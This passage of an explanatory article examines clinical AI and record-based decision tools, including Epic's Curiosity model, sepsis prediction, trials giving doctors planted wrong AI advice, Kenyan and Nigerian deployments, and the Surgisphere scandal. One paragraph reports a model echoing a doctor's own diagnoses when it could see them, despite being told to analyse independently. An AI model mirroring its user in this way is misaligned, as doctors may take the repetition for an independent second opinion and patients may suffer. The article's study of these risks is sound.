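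The missing measure of uncertainty could matter as much as the missing adjustment. Suppose the screen shows that 62% of similar patients reached a normal blood pressure on one drug and 58% on another. If 50 patients took each drug, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in favour of the second drug to 23 in favour of the first. If 5,000 took each, it runs from 2 to 6 points in favour of the first. The screen would show the same two percentages in both cases. A strict enough definition of "similar" can leave only 50 patients on each drug, even from a pool of 320 million.

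In an essay for STAT (2024), Saurabh Gombar, who co-founded Atropos Health, warned about "patients like mine" tools in records systems. He imagines a man whose blood pressure stays high after six months on a low dose of losartan. The system finds 10,000 similar patients and shows their blood pressure and heart attack risk on half a dozen treatments. Hydrochlorothiazide looks best, so the doctor adds it. A year later the man has gout, a painful joint disease that the drug makes more likely.

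Gombar sells a competing product, and one case of gout doesn't show that the prescription was wrong. But his example does reveal a weakness, because a display of two outcomes leaves out any other harms from treatment. He also points out that the same person can have high blood pressure at many points in life. Unless the software compares patients at the same point in their treatment, the most intensive treatment is likely to look best.

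Best Care Choices has the advantage of working during the visit, with the patient's details already entered, and it draws on far more cases than any doctor remembers. TechTarget reports that early users have sometimes found that the most common drug is not the best one for a certain type of patient. That may be a useful discovery, but confounding would produce the same result if doctors gave the usual drug to nearly everyone and kept a less common one for people likely to do well. Neither Epic's descriptions nor the August reports include figures on whether patients did better where doctors had the tool.

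### Look-Alikes and the doctor at another hospital

Look-Alikes is for cases too rare for an average to mean much. Epic was developing it in 2022, when Cosmos covered 163 million people, according to WisPolitics' *Researchers aim to improve rare disease care through Epic database* (2022). The doctor searches for patients with a similar condition or set of symptoms, and the tool connects the doctor with colleagues who may have treated them.

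This might have helped Frankovich in 2010, when few of her hospital's earlier patients closely resembled the girl with lupus. A doctor elsewhere might have told her how a similar child had responded to an anticoagulant, or mentioned a bleed that the codes didn't capture.

She would have got one more doctor's experience, which is open to the faults of memory that the Green Button was meant to correct. Its advantage is that both doctors know it is an anecdote, whereas a percentage on a screen can rest on almost as few patients without the doctor realizing it.

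Faulkner said that doctors had used Look-Alikes 25,000 times in a year. That averages about 11 uses for each of the 2,346 hospitals in Cosmos, which seems reasonable for a tool meant for medical mysteries. The count doesn't measure how many searches found a match, how many of the other doctors replied, or whether any treatment changed.

### How Curiosity simulates a future

Curiosity doesn't look up similar patients when a doctor asks a question. It is a *generative medical event model*, which works like a language model but predicts coded medical events instead of words. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, describe the first version, which they called CoMET. It produces a prediction in four steps:

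1. Software turns each patient's record into a sequence of *tokens*, the units the model reads. CoMET had 7,105 of them. Part of a sequence might be: office visit begins, type 2 diabetes, long-term blood sugar in the highest tenth of results, metformin ordered, visit ends, three to six months pass.
2. During training, the model sees the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model to make the token that really came next more probable. Epic used the records of 118 million adults and kept back a tenth of them for testing.
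3. To predict one patient's future, the model reads that patient's history and draws the next event at random, in line with the probabilities. It adds the event to the history and draws again, until the simulation covers, say, two years.
4. The software runs many simulations and counts. If a stroke occurs in 9 of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 9 ÷ 60 = 15%.

The same 60 simulated futures can be used to answer many questions, because they also contain hospital stays, new diagnoses and test results. The conventional approach requires training a separate model for each question.

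Counting simulated futures adds its own sampling error. With *n* simulations and a true model probability *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For 15% and 60 simulations, that is 4.6 percentage points, so another run could easily give 10% or 20% for the same patient. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the model's probability of a disease is 1%, there is a 55% chance (0.99^60) that none of the 60 futures includes it, and the estimate will be zero. Running more simulations reduces the error but takes proportionally more computing. Waxler and colleagues found that predictions of new diseases, which were rare in their test, were particularly sensitive to the number of simulations.

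The model also predicts what someone will record, which can differ from what happens. The newer version can simulate a death, but a hospital may never learn that a patient died at home.

### How good the predictions are

Waxler and colleagues, who work at Epic, Microsoft and Yale, compared CoMET on 78 tasks with models that were each trained for a single task. Their main score was the *AUROC*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

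The largest version of CoMET matched or beat the specialised models on most tasks. For predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, it scored 0.770 against 0.717. It also did better on four of five tasks about sudden worsening of a chronic disease, such as an asthma attack. But it was worse at predicting every heart and stroke diagnosis tested in patients treated for high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why. For predicting first diagnoses of six diseases, it had the higher AUROC for only one, although it scored higher for all six on a measure better suited to rare events.

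For most of the liver, pancreas and joint diseases tested, CoMET gave more than half of the patients at least a 10% risk of the right disease before their doctors recorded it. Waxler and colleagues could not tell whether CoMET had detected the disease before anyone suspected it or was responding to tests that doctors had ordered because they already suspected it. For acute pancreatitis, CoMET was hardly better than chance until the day of the diagnosis.

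Epic now calls the series Curiosity. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version that adds children, deaths, blood pressure and weight. Callahan and Shah, from the Stanford consultation service, are co-authors. The new version scored 0.799 on hospital readmission, compared with 0.772 for the earlier one, and its errors in predicting test results were 18–46% smaller. It was slightly worse than the earlier one at predicting new asthma in adults. It predicted sickle cell crises less well in children (0.820–0.847) than in adults (0.915).

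The testing discarded simulations that ran out of space before the end of the period. Nagarathnam and colleagues note that this happens more often when a simulated future contains many events. The sickest patients tend to have the most events, so the remaining futures may be too healthy.

*Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, a preprint by Yale researchers, tested Curiosity on the records of 3,000 adults who went home from an emergency department in 2022 after treatment for abdominal pain. About 4.1% came back within 30 days and were admitted to hospital. Curiosity predicted this with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method trained on the same task.

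The study also divided the possible courses of events into 36 types, based on when patients returned and what happened next. Curiosity's top prediction was correct for 45.9% of patients, compared with 41.0% for XGBoost. Curiosity was clearly better than XGBoost at ranking patients by risk of admission, but only slightly better at predicting what would happen to each one. The 3,000 patients were not in the training data, but they also came from Cosmos. The result doesn't show how well Curiosity would work in a hospital outside Cosmos or in a later year.

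All of this testing used old records. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that "several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible", and call for tests on new patients and checks at each hospital. Their paper appeared four months before the planned release. Twenty organisations are now validating Curiosity, and Epic says it will evaluate each use separately before adding it to daily work.

The most convincing early uses are in planning. A hospital that knows how many patients are likely to return can arrange beds, staff and follow-up calls. Eddie Qureshi, who runs a company that works on hospital payments, told Fierce Healthcare that such forecasts could help hospitals avoid financial penalties for readmissions. Planning requires only a forecast of what will probably happen, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen under each option.

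### How a correct forecast can lead to the wrong choice

Suppose 1,000 people go home from an emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain. The doctors book a check-up within two days for the 200 who look most unwell. The check-up halves their chance of a later hospital admission. Nobody enters a code for "looks unwell", so apart from the check-up, the two groups' records are alike.

| | Patients | Admitted within 30 days | Rate if nobody had a check-up |
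|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20% |
| No check-up | 800 | 24 (3%) | 3% |

An event model trained on these records would learn the rates correctly. If a doctor added a check-up to a patient's history and ran the simulations, about 10% of the futures would include an admission, compared with about 3% without the check-up. A doctor who assumed the check-up caused the difference would conclude that it more than triples the risk of admission, and might cancel it. For a patient who looks unwell, cancelling it would raise the risk from 10% to 20%.

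A forecast can mislead even if nobody adds a treatment to it. The overall admission rate is 4.4%, partly because the check-ups prevent some admissions. If a manager saw that low figure and stopped paying for the check-ups, the rate would rise to 6.4%.

Nagarathnam and colleagues tested predictions of blood sugar and cholesterol after a change of drug, but write that predicting such results "is not equivalent to estimating the causal effect of changing care". Waxler and colleagues had left for future work what-if questions, such as what would happen if a patient started metformin today.

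Faulkner was less careful in August, when she said that Curiosity could offer possible answers "even when there's no published study to review". That is reasonable if a doctor wants to know a patient's risk under usual care, but a doctor choosing between drugs would have no trial results to check whether the forecast favors the wrong one.

### The sepsis model

Epic has already put one prediction model into hundreds of hospitals. The model, released in 2018, calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from the record, and hospitals used it to alert staff. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Several outside teams, including one led by Andrew Wong in 2021, then found that the model performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores from such tests ranged from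 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects a serious infection, so an alert based on the prescription adds little information. The model also worked better in some hospitals than in others.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version replaced a fixed-weight formula with a more flexible model that each hospital trains on its own patients. Epic also adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis. In Epic's own tests at three sites, the new version scored 0.83 to 0.86.

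Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four American health systems. The new version was better in all four:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

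The second row assumes that each hospital sets its alarm to catch 60% of cases. Even with version 2, at least 74 of every 100 flagged patients didn't develop sepsis. The test left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10–30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. This difference supports the demand for local checks on Curiosity. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the scores, so their study doesn't show whether the alerts saved lives.

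Better versions also take a long time to replace worse ones. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the first.

### When advice comes back as data

Epic presents constant updating as a strength because Curiosity's data will reflect "evolving clinical practices". But once doctors follow the tools, the tools will cause some of those changes.

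Take an invented example with two blood-pressure drugs, A and B, that work equally well. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are ordinary cases, and 65% of them reach a normal blood pressure on either drug. The other 200 are hard to treat, and only 40% do. At first doctors divide both kinds of patient evenly between the drugs, so the true success rate is 60% for each. By chance, the display shows A slightly ahead. Doctors start giving A to 90% of the ordinary patients, but continue to divide the difficult ones evenly. The next year's records look like this:

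| | Ordinary patients | Hard-to-treat patients | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 720 | 100 | 62% |
| Drug B | 80 | 100 | 51% |

The display now shows A ahead by 11 points, but only because doctors followed its earlier advice. This lead gives doctors even more reason to choose A, so the next year's records will contain even fewer ordinary patients on B. Matching could correct the comparison, but only if the records identify which patients are hard to treat.

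When a hospital acts on a model's risk forecasts, retraining the model on the resulting records can undo the benefit. Suppose a model gives certain patients a 20% risk of readmission, and the hospital has a nurse telephone everyone above 15%. The calls cut the rate to 10%. A model retrained on the new records then gives these patients a 10% risk, which is below the cut-off. The calls stop, and the rate goes back to 20%.

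To avoid this, analysts need to know which decisions a tool influenced. CoMET's vocabulary had tokens for diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures, but none for advice a doctor had seen on a screen. The model therefore could not directly distinguish a doctor's independent choice from one that followed a recommendation.

The tools have probably had little effect on the records so far. Curiosity's training data stop in April 2025, before any hospital could use the model in care, and fewer than one in five of the organisations in Cosmos have Best Care Choices. This is therefore a good time to start recording what the tools showed each doctor. Epic could also introduce the tools in randomly chosen clinics first. The other clinics would supply records unaffected by the tools, and comparing the two groups would show whether patients benefit.

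### Whether patients should hear the numbers

In *Epic's "Emmie" Chatbot Enhances the Patient Voice*, health-care consultant Michael Millenson argues that doctors should have to tell patients what Cosmos shows, because informed consent requires it. If a database holds the likely outcomes of a treatment for people with a patient's clinical profile, he says, the doctor shouldn't keep them from the patient, who has to live with the result. He also wants patients to be able to look up different hospitals' results for themselves.

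The argument is strong where the number is a sound estimate of risk. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would surely want to know that 30% of similar patients were back in hospital within a month, and a doctor's impression is a poor substitute. The argument is weaker for comparisons of treatments, because a duty to disclose unadjusted figures would oblige a urologist to give patients the misleading overall rates for kidney-stone surgery. Patients are even less likely than doctors to spot the error. Epic would have to publish how it chooses similar patients and what it adjusts for before such a duty could be fair to patients.

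According to Epic's 2023 overview, the de-identified version of Cosmos omits the name of the hospital that supplied each record, so comparing hospitals would require a different dataset.

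## Trials of doctors given faulty AI advice

Every tool described so far leaves the decision to a doctor, who is supposed to notice a wrong answer before it affects the patient. Researchers have tested this safeguard by giving doctors wrong advice. They were looking for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it.

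### Three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in writing, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry (Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*), the errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

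Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had seen:

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap in correct diagnoses on the cases with errors was about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

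The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, and nobody can tell how much of it is automation bias. The advice also contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a good tool would make, which might have made some doctors more wary. And because the cases were written, the doctors couldn't examine patients, question them or ask them to come back the next week, so they had fewer chances to discover a mistake than they would in a clinic.

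### Experience gives partial protection

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

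*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or from a radiologist.

The doctors whom AI advice helps most may also be the most vulnerable when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of that benefit disappeared when the lists were biased, and making the model reason for longer did not restore it. This matters for OpenEvidence because doctors often use it for questions outside their specialty.

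One trial in live care found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify from physicians' notes which physicians had received an assessment, and did hardly better than chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had barely used the assessments.

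### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work. Most are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship. When a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the AI Consult software sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until it is acknowledged by the clinician, who can still keep the original plan.

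Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and said the child "would have just gone home" without it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave an AI decision support tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the rest, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

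Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published effects imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

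The tool needed a good deal of support from managers. At first, about 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%.

A later trial at Penda's clinics was designed to measure the tool's effect on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinical officer had the tool (2.2%) and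 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%).

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

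Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the usual mistake must have been to disregard it, which is the opposite of automation bias.

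### Better notes or better care

Both Penda studies found improvements in clinicians' notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the notes more than the care, and a study in Nigeria suggests that this happens.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. Each health worker examined a patient, wrote a plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and the health worker's plans did not affect the treatment. The physician later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

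The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and nearly always said that the model had helped. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. Senior doctors also compared the plans for 59 selected patients, using only the written records. They found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans, whereas the physicians who had met those patients saw a drop of 4 points, which could be due to chance. The senior doctors may have judged long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known things about the patients that no one had written down.

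The study also measured how well the health workers filtered the model's advice. Of the changes the model suggested, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. The health workers adopted about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, only slightly better than the 53% expected from picking at random.

In one case, human review turned a good suggestion from the model into a mistake. The suggestion was to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

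### Who should go first

A tool that checks a doctor's plan may still be preferable to one that writes it. If the checker misses a problem, the doctor's plan stands, so the patient is no worse off than without the tool. But if a model writes the plan and omits a necessary step, the doctor may have no plan of their own to compare it with. Most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' test of AI advice were omissions of this kind.

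Suppose a doctor working alone overlooks a necessary step in 10% of cases and a model overlooks it in 20%. If they err independently and one corrects the other's plan, the step is missing in only 2% of cases (10% × 20%), whoever goes first. But reading a finished plan from the model may make the doctor less alert. If the doctor fails to notice half of the model's omissions, the step is missing in 10% of cases (20% × 50%). When the model checks the doctor's plan instead, the doctor may disregard its alerts, as doctors often did at Penda. If the doctor ignores half of them, the step is missing in 6% of cases (the 2% that both overlook plus half of the 8% that the model flags).

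A checker can also give false reassurance. Korom and colleagues report that physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of the Penda visits where AI Consult's last treatment signal was green.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and analysis from a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first and could then revise. The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, up from 75% before the doctors saw the AI's analysis. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, though the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

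This doesn't settle which order is safer. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, and the model alone scored at least as well as the doctors using it, so deferring to it usually helped. After the doctor-first group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial also revealed a weakness in the doctor-first design. The software instructed the model to analyse each case independently, but the model could see the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor could mistake this repetition for a second opinion. A better design might record the model's answer before showing it the doctor's. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes something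 similar, but only as a hypothesis to test.

### An eleven-minute course

Duke University's hospitals have tried to make answers easier to check. Their tool, Scout, searches a single patient's record and attaches a citation to every claim. Clicking a citation shows the original note or test result. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in 11 months, mostly to summarise or find information for a patient's care. These figures don't measure how carefully people checked its answers. Duke opened Scout to all its doctors in July 2026 and required them to take a course of about 11 minutes before using it.

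Some mistakes were not obvious even with citations. While testing a task that drafted discharge summaries, clinicians found that Scout sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. Duke caught it before the task went into use and instructed Scout to copy doses word for word and never calculate them.

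*KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey at 12 organisations that use Epic's records system, in which fewer than 25% of clinicians who used AI tools agreed that they had received adequate training in managing AI-generated content. The article overstates this result by describing the other 75% as "without guidance", since some may have had training they thought inadequate. More training may help, but 20 hours of it did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors.

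### What a doctor can check in a record study

A doctor who doubts an answer from OpenEvidence can open the cited paper and look for the passage that supports it. With Scout, the doctor can read the original note. A comparison from ChatRWD or Cosmos has no such passage, because it summarises many patients whose charts the doctor can't open. The result can also be wrong when every individual record is accurate. Checking it means inspecting at least three parts of the study:

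| Part | What the doctor needs to know | What is realistic during a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Phenotype | Whether the codes and rules select the right patients | Scanning a short list for drugs or operations that don't belong |
| Comparator | Why earlier doctors chose one treatment over the other | Thinking of the likely reasons |
| Adjustment | Whether the records contain those reasons and the analysis balanced them | Looking for them in a table that compares the two groups |

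The doctor's knowledge is most useful for judging the comparator. A urologist knows that surgeons choose an operation partly by the size of the stone, and can see within a minute whether the report mentions size. If the report doesn't mention it, the urologist has good reason to distrust the comparison, however many patients it includes. But even when the report does, the urologist can't tell how often size was missing from the records or whether a date rule distorted the groups.

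Those checks need the code, the data and time. Even the nine expert teams that spent a day rebuilding one published cohort selected very different patients. Each report could more realistically state how often the software gave a false result on questions with known answers.

Doctors are also unlikely to learn from experience that a record study misled them. They often discover a wrong diagnosis when the patient doesn't improve. But if one drug fails in 20% of patients and another in 30%, most patients do well on either, and a single failure doesn't show that the doctor chose the worse drug.

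In the Pakistani trial, a trained doctor could have recognised the errors from the case description, but the fact that would expose the error in a confounded record study may be missing from both the report and the database.

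## Surgisphere and Practice Fusion: two cases of misuse

In the Pakistani trial, researchers planted the errors to see how doctors would respond, but in two cases that became public in 2020, companies offered bad advice for use with real patients. Surgisphere, an analytics firm in Illinois, supplied findings from patient records that no outsider could verify. Practice Fusion, a records company in San Francisco, took money from an opioid maker to show doctors an alert about pain.

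### A severity score from 13,500 patients

Sapan Desai, a vascular surgeon, founded Surgisphere in 2008. It had six employees, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. In early 2020 the company said it could draw on the records of Covid-19 patients in hospitals around the world.

One of Surgisphere's first Covid-19 products was a bedside scoring tool, developed with the African Federation for Emergency Medicine (AFEM) for hospitals with little oxygen and few ventilators. AFEM announced it on 2 April in *COVID-19 Severity Scoring Tool for low resourced settings* (Wallis, 2020), and said that it was developed using machine learning on data from 13,500 patients. An early assessment suggested that the tool classified 93.6% of patients correctly, overestimated severity in 5.7% and underestimated it in 0.8%.

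According to the *COVID-19 Severity Scoring Tool User Guide*, a clinician opened a page on Surgisphere's website and entered the patient's age, other illnesses, alertness, vital signs, chest sounds and ability to walk. The page then put the patient in one of three categories: critical (probably needs a ventilator), severe (probably needs oxygen) or moderate to mild (probably needs neither). A paper version assigned the same categories by adding up points.

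A patient who is breathing fast and can't walk is probably very ill, so the tool may have sorted many people sensibly. But clinicians could not tell whether the weight it gave to each sign was based on data from real patients. One clue in the announcement was its figure of 500,000 confirmed cases worldwide, which meant that a company with six employees was claiming to hold hospital data on one in every 37 people known to have caught the disease.

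### From The Lancet to a paused trial

Research papers based on Surgisphere's data soon followed. In an April preprint on ivermectin, a drug against parasites, Desai and his co-authors reported that 0.7% of Covid-19 patients who took it died, compared with 18.6% of those who didn't. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that a revised version of the preprint, which compared matched patients, raised the death rate among those who took the drug to 1.4%. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, several countries began testing ivermectin because of the preprint. On 1 May the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) published a Surgisphere study of heart disease and Covid-19 in 8,910 patients.

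The most influential paper appeared in *The Lancet* on 22 May. It covered 96,032 patients from 671 hospitals on six continents, according to The Scientist. It linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against Covid-19, to about 30% more deaths and to dangerous heart rhythms.

The World Health Organization (WHO) was testing hydroxychloroquine in its Solidarity trial, which had enrolled nearly 3,500 patients. The trial's executive group met the day after the paper came out. On May 25, WHO announced that the group had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial while a safety board reviewed the data, according to Rev's transcript, *World Health Organization (WHO) Coronavirus Press Conference May 25* (2020). British regulators asked for a pause in all hydroxychloroquine trials, and France halted its own.

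Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist, told reporters that observational studies are subject to bias, "however large they may be", and that randomised trials had to settle the question. WHO's stated doubts were therefore about confounding, and people with that concern don't usually ask whether the patients exist. A short pause was a sensible precaution if the patients were real.

### Figures that could not be right

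Other researchers began comparing the papers with public statistics. On 28 May James Watson, a statistician at an Oxford research unit in Thailand, published an open letter to *The Lancet* and the paper's authors. *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson and colleagues, 2020) had 201 signatories and raised ten objections. A second letter, *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results* (Watson and colleagues, 2020), dealt with the *NEJM* paper.

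| Place | Surgisphere's data | Why the figure was implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 346 confirmed patients in three hospitals by 15 March | The whole country had reported 191 cases by 18 March |
| United Kingdom | 706 confirmed patients in seven hospitals by 15 March, or about 101 each | No London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases |
| Australia | Deaths in five hospitals | More than the country's total hospital deaths from Covid-19 in that period |
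| Africa | Nearly 25% of the continent's cases and 40% of its deaths | Few hospitals there had the electronic records and heart monitoring that the paper implied |

The statistics also looked wrong. The width of a confidence interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so a reader can estimate the number of deaths from the interval. The interval printed for Australia implied about twice as many deaths as the paper reported. With the reported number, it should have been about 1.4 times (√2) as wide on the logarithmic scale that analysts use for hazard ratios.

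In the *NEJM* paper, the odds of dying were about five times as high for patients over 80 as for children under 10. In French data, they were 76 times as high for people over 80 as for people under 20. The slightly different age groups can't explain a gap that large.

Surgisphere said that it had filed one Asian hospital under Australia by mistake. Watson and colleagues had also pointed out that patients on different continents looked suspiciously alike. In a correction, *The Lancet* explained that the table showing these patients contained matched and weighted data instead of the raw figures. Watson told The BMJ, in *Covid-19*, that the correction dealt with only one of the ten concerns.

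### The refused audit

Watson and colleagues had asked for the data. Mandeep Mehra, the lead author of both papers, replied that agreements with governments and hospitals did not allow him to share them. He and two of his *Lancet* co-authors then arranged an independent review, with Desai's consent. The reviewers were to trace where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis.

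Surgisphere would not give the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, saying that this would break its agreements and confidentiality rules. The reviewers withdrew. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, without their co-author Desai, asked *The Lancet* to retract the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources" (*Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, 2020). The *NEJM* paper was retracted by its authors for the same reason. Both retractions came about two weeks after the *Lancet* paper appeared.

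WHO had already decided to resume. On 3 June it said that the safety board had reviewed the trial's own data on deaths and found no reason to change the protocol, according to Rev's transcript. Two days later the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among hospital patients, as *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts. Their result doesn't vindicate the *Lancet* paper. They could answer the question because they had randomised patients, and a longer pause in such trials would have delayed the answer.

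AFEM withdrew the scoring tool on 5 June. In a statement reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Group withdraws COVID-19 scoring tool based on Surgisphere data* (2020), the federation said it was embarrassed to have promoted the tool and called withdrawal "the only right choice". By 8 June, none of Surgisphere's four Covid-19 tools remained on its website, according to Offord's *Surgisphere Fallout Hits African Nonprofit's COVID-19 Efforts*. In *African Federation for Emergency Medicine resources for managing COVID-19* (Wallis, 2020), the federation referred clinicians to WHO's guidelines and said it was building a new tool from verifiable data. Researchers later derived a replacement from the records of patients in Sudan, and *Validation of a severity scoring tool for Covid-19 illness in Sudan* was designed to test it.

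The original tool had been available for two months. The *Lancet* paper was retracted after two weeks, largely because it reported figures by continent that outsiders could compare with official counts. For the tool, AFEM and Surgisphere had published little more than the number of patients and an accuracy rate.

### Which checks failed

Several people could have stopped the *Lancet* paper before it affected a trial. Only Surgisphere had access to the database, so the paper's co-authors put their names to results they couldn't verify, and the journal's reviewers couldn't verify them either. According to *The BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *NEJM* had both signed a pledge on sharing Covid-19 data, but *The Lancet* published this paper without a statement on whether the data were available. Watson and colleagues also objected that there had been no ethics review.

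*The Lancet* changed its rules afterwards. More than one author must now have "directly accessed and verified the data", The Hospitalist reports. For papers that use large real-world datasets, at least one reviewer must know the dataset well enough to judge its strengths and limits (FDAnews, *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data*).

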